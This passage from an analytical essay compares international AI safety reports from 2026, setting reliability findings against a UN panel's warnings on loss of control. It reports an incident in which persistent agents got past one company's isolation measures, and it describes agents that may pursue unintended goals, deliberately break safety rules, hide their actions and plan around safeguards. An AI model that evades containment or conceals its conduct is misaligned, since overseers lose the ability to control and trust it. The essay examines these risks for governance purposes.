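The panel concludes that AI systems aren't ready for high-stakes use unless people have adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned. This sounds more permissive than the conclusion of Bengio and colleagues, but it also covers narrower systems. The panel argues that systems built for one task are easier to govern in high-stakes settings, and it wants guardrails against inadvertent clinical use of general-purpose AI.

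The panel warns that having a person review the work at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. The physicians who missed two-thirds of CORA's errors are a good example. The panel would assign people mainly to tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or a lot of context, or that software can't yet verify.

### Is safeguarding "unravelling"?

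The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was much more pessimistic in September, when it published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states, "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

According to the press release, the immediate lesson is that the people responsible overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards aren't advancing as fast as capabilities. The panel is more worried about how developers now train agents, because an agent may come out of training with aims nobody gave it, deliberately break safety rules and hide what it has done. Today's safeguards might then stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them.

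In the summary of its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argued only that stopping this incident doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable agents. The panel didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research.

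Set beside the finding that failures have generally become less likely, "unravelling" looks like a contradiction. But the two statements mostly concern different failures:

| | Bengio and colleagues on reliability | UN panel's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | A system makes a mistake | An agent pursues a goal that conflicts with what people intended |
| Evidence | Many studies, some of them from 2023 | One incident in 2026, with related research |
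| Effect of greater capability | Many failures become less likely | Agents may find more loopholes and hide their actions better |

Ordinary mistakes don't change in response to a safeguard, so a citation checker that catches 80% of invented court cases this month will probably catch about the same share next month, provided the model and the questions stay the same. An agent trying to get past a restriction may keep looking until it finds a gap, so the safeguard's success rate on earlier attempts may not last.

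The incident is strong evidence that one company's isolation measures failed against persistent agents, but it has no bearing on whether retrieval reduces fabrication or whether tests catch faulty code. "Unravelling" is therefore too sweeping a description of safeguards in general, though it may be fair for those that work only if an agent doesn't try to get around them.

The reported evidence on loss of control changed between February and September. In February, Bengio and colleagues treated loss of control separately from reliability and named three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that allows it. They saw only early signs of the necessary capabilities. In the September press release, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all come together in a real system.

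Part of this change comes from how loss of control is defined. In February, it meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The panel's brief defines it as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face incident is much closer to the second definition than to the first, because people did stop it.

### Criticism of the two bodies

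Before either full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was published, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, credited the report with accomplishing a great deal in a short time but noted its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. The mandate has since continued, and the Carnegie Endowment was one of the report's reviewers in 2026. The scope has narrowed further. Bengio and colleagues defend this by arguing that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that the UN panel covers broader concerns.

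The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has faced questions about its emphasis and its independence. The official page for its *Preliminary Report* gives the central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The day after the September brief came out, *Facts Over Fear* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. The two messages are compatible, but each on its own would give a reader a very different idea of the panel's views.

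Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". A few days earlier, the panel had stated that its secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work and that the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. Those rules address UN interference, not ties to donors. Such ties are a good reason to check the evidence the panel cites, though they wouldn't make its findings wrong.

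A third international group, writing for the World Internet Conference, emphasises different risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) ranks misuse, false information and risks to critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not understood well enough. This group isn't fully separate either, since Malcolm Murray of SaferAI contributed to its report and led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report*.

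Qiao and colleagues also examined how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment, and the same was true of arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. These figures don't measure how often AI fails, but they suggest that most of these countries would struggle to tell whether failures were becoming rarer.
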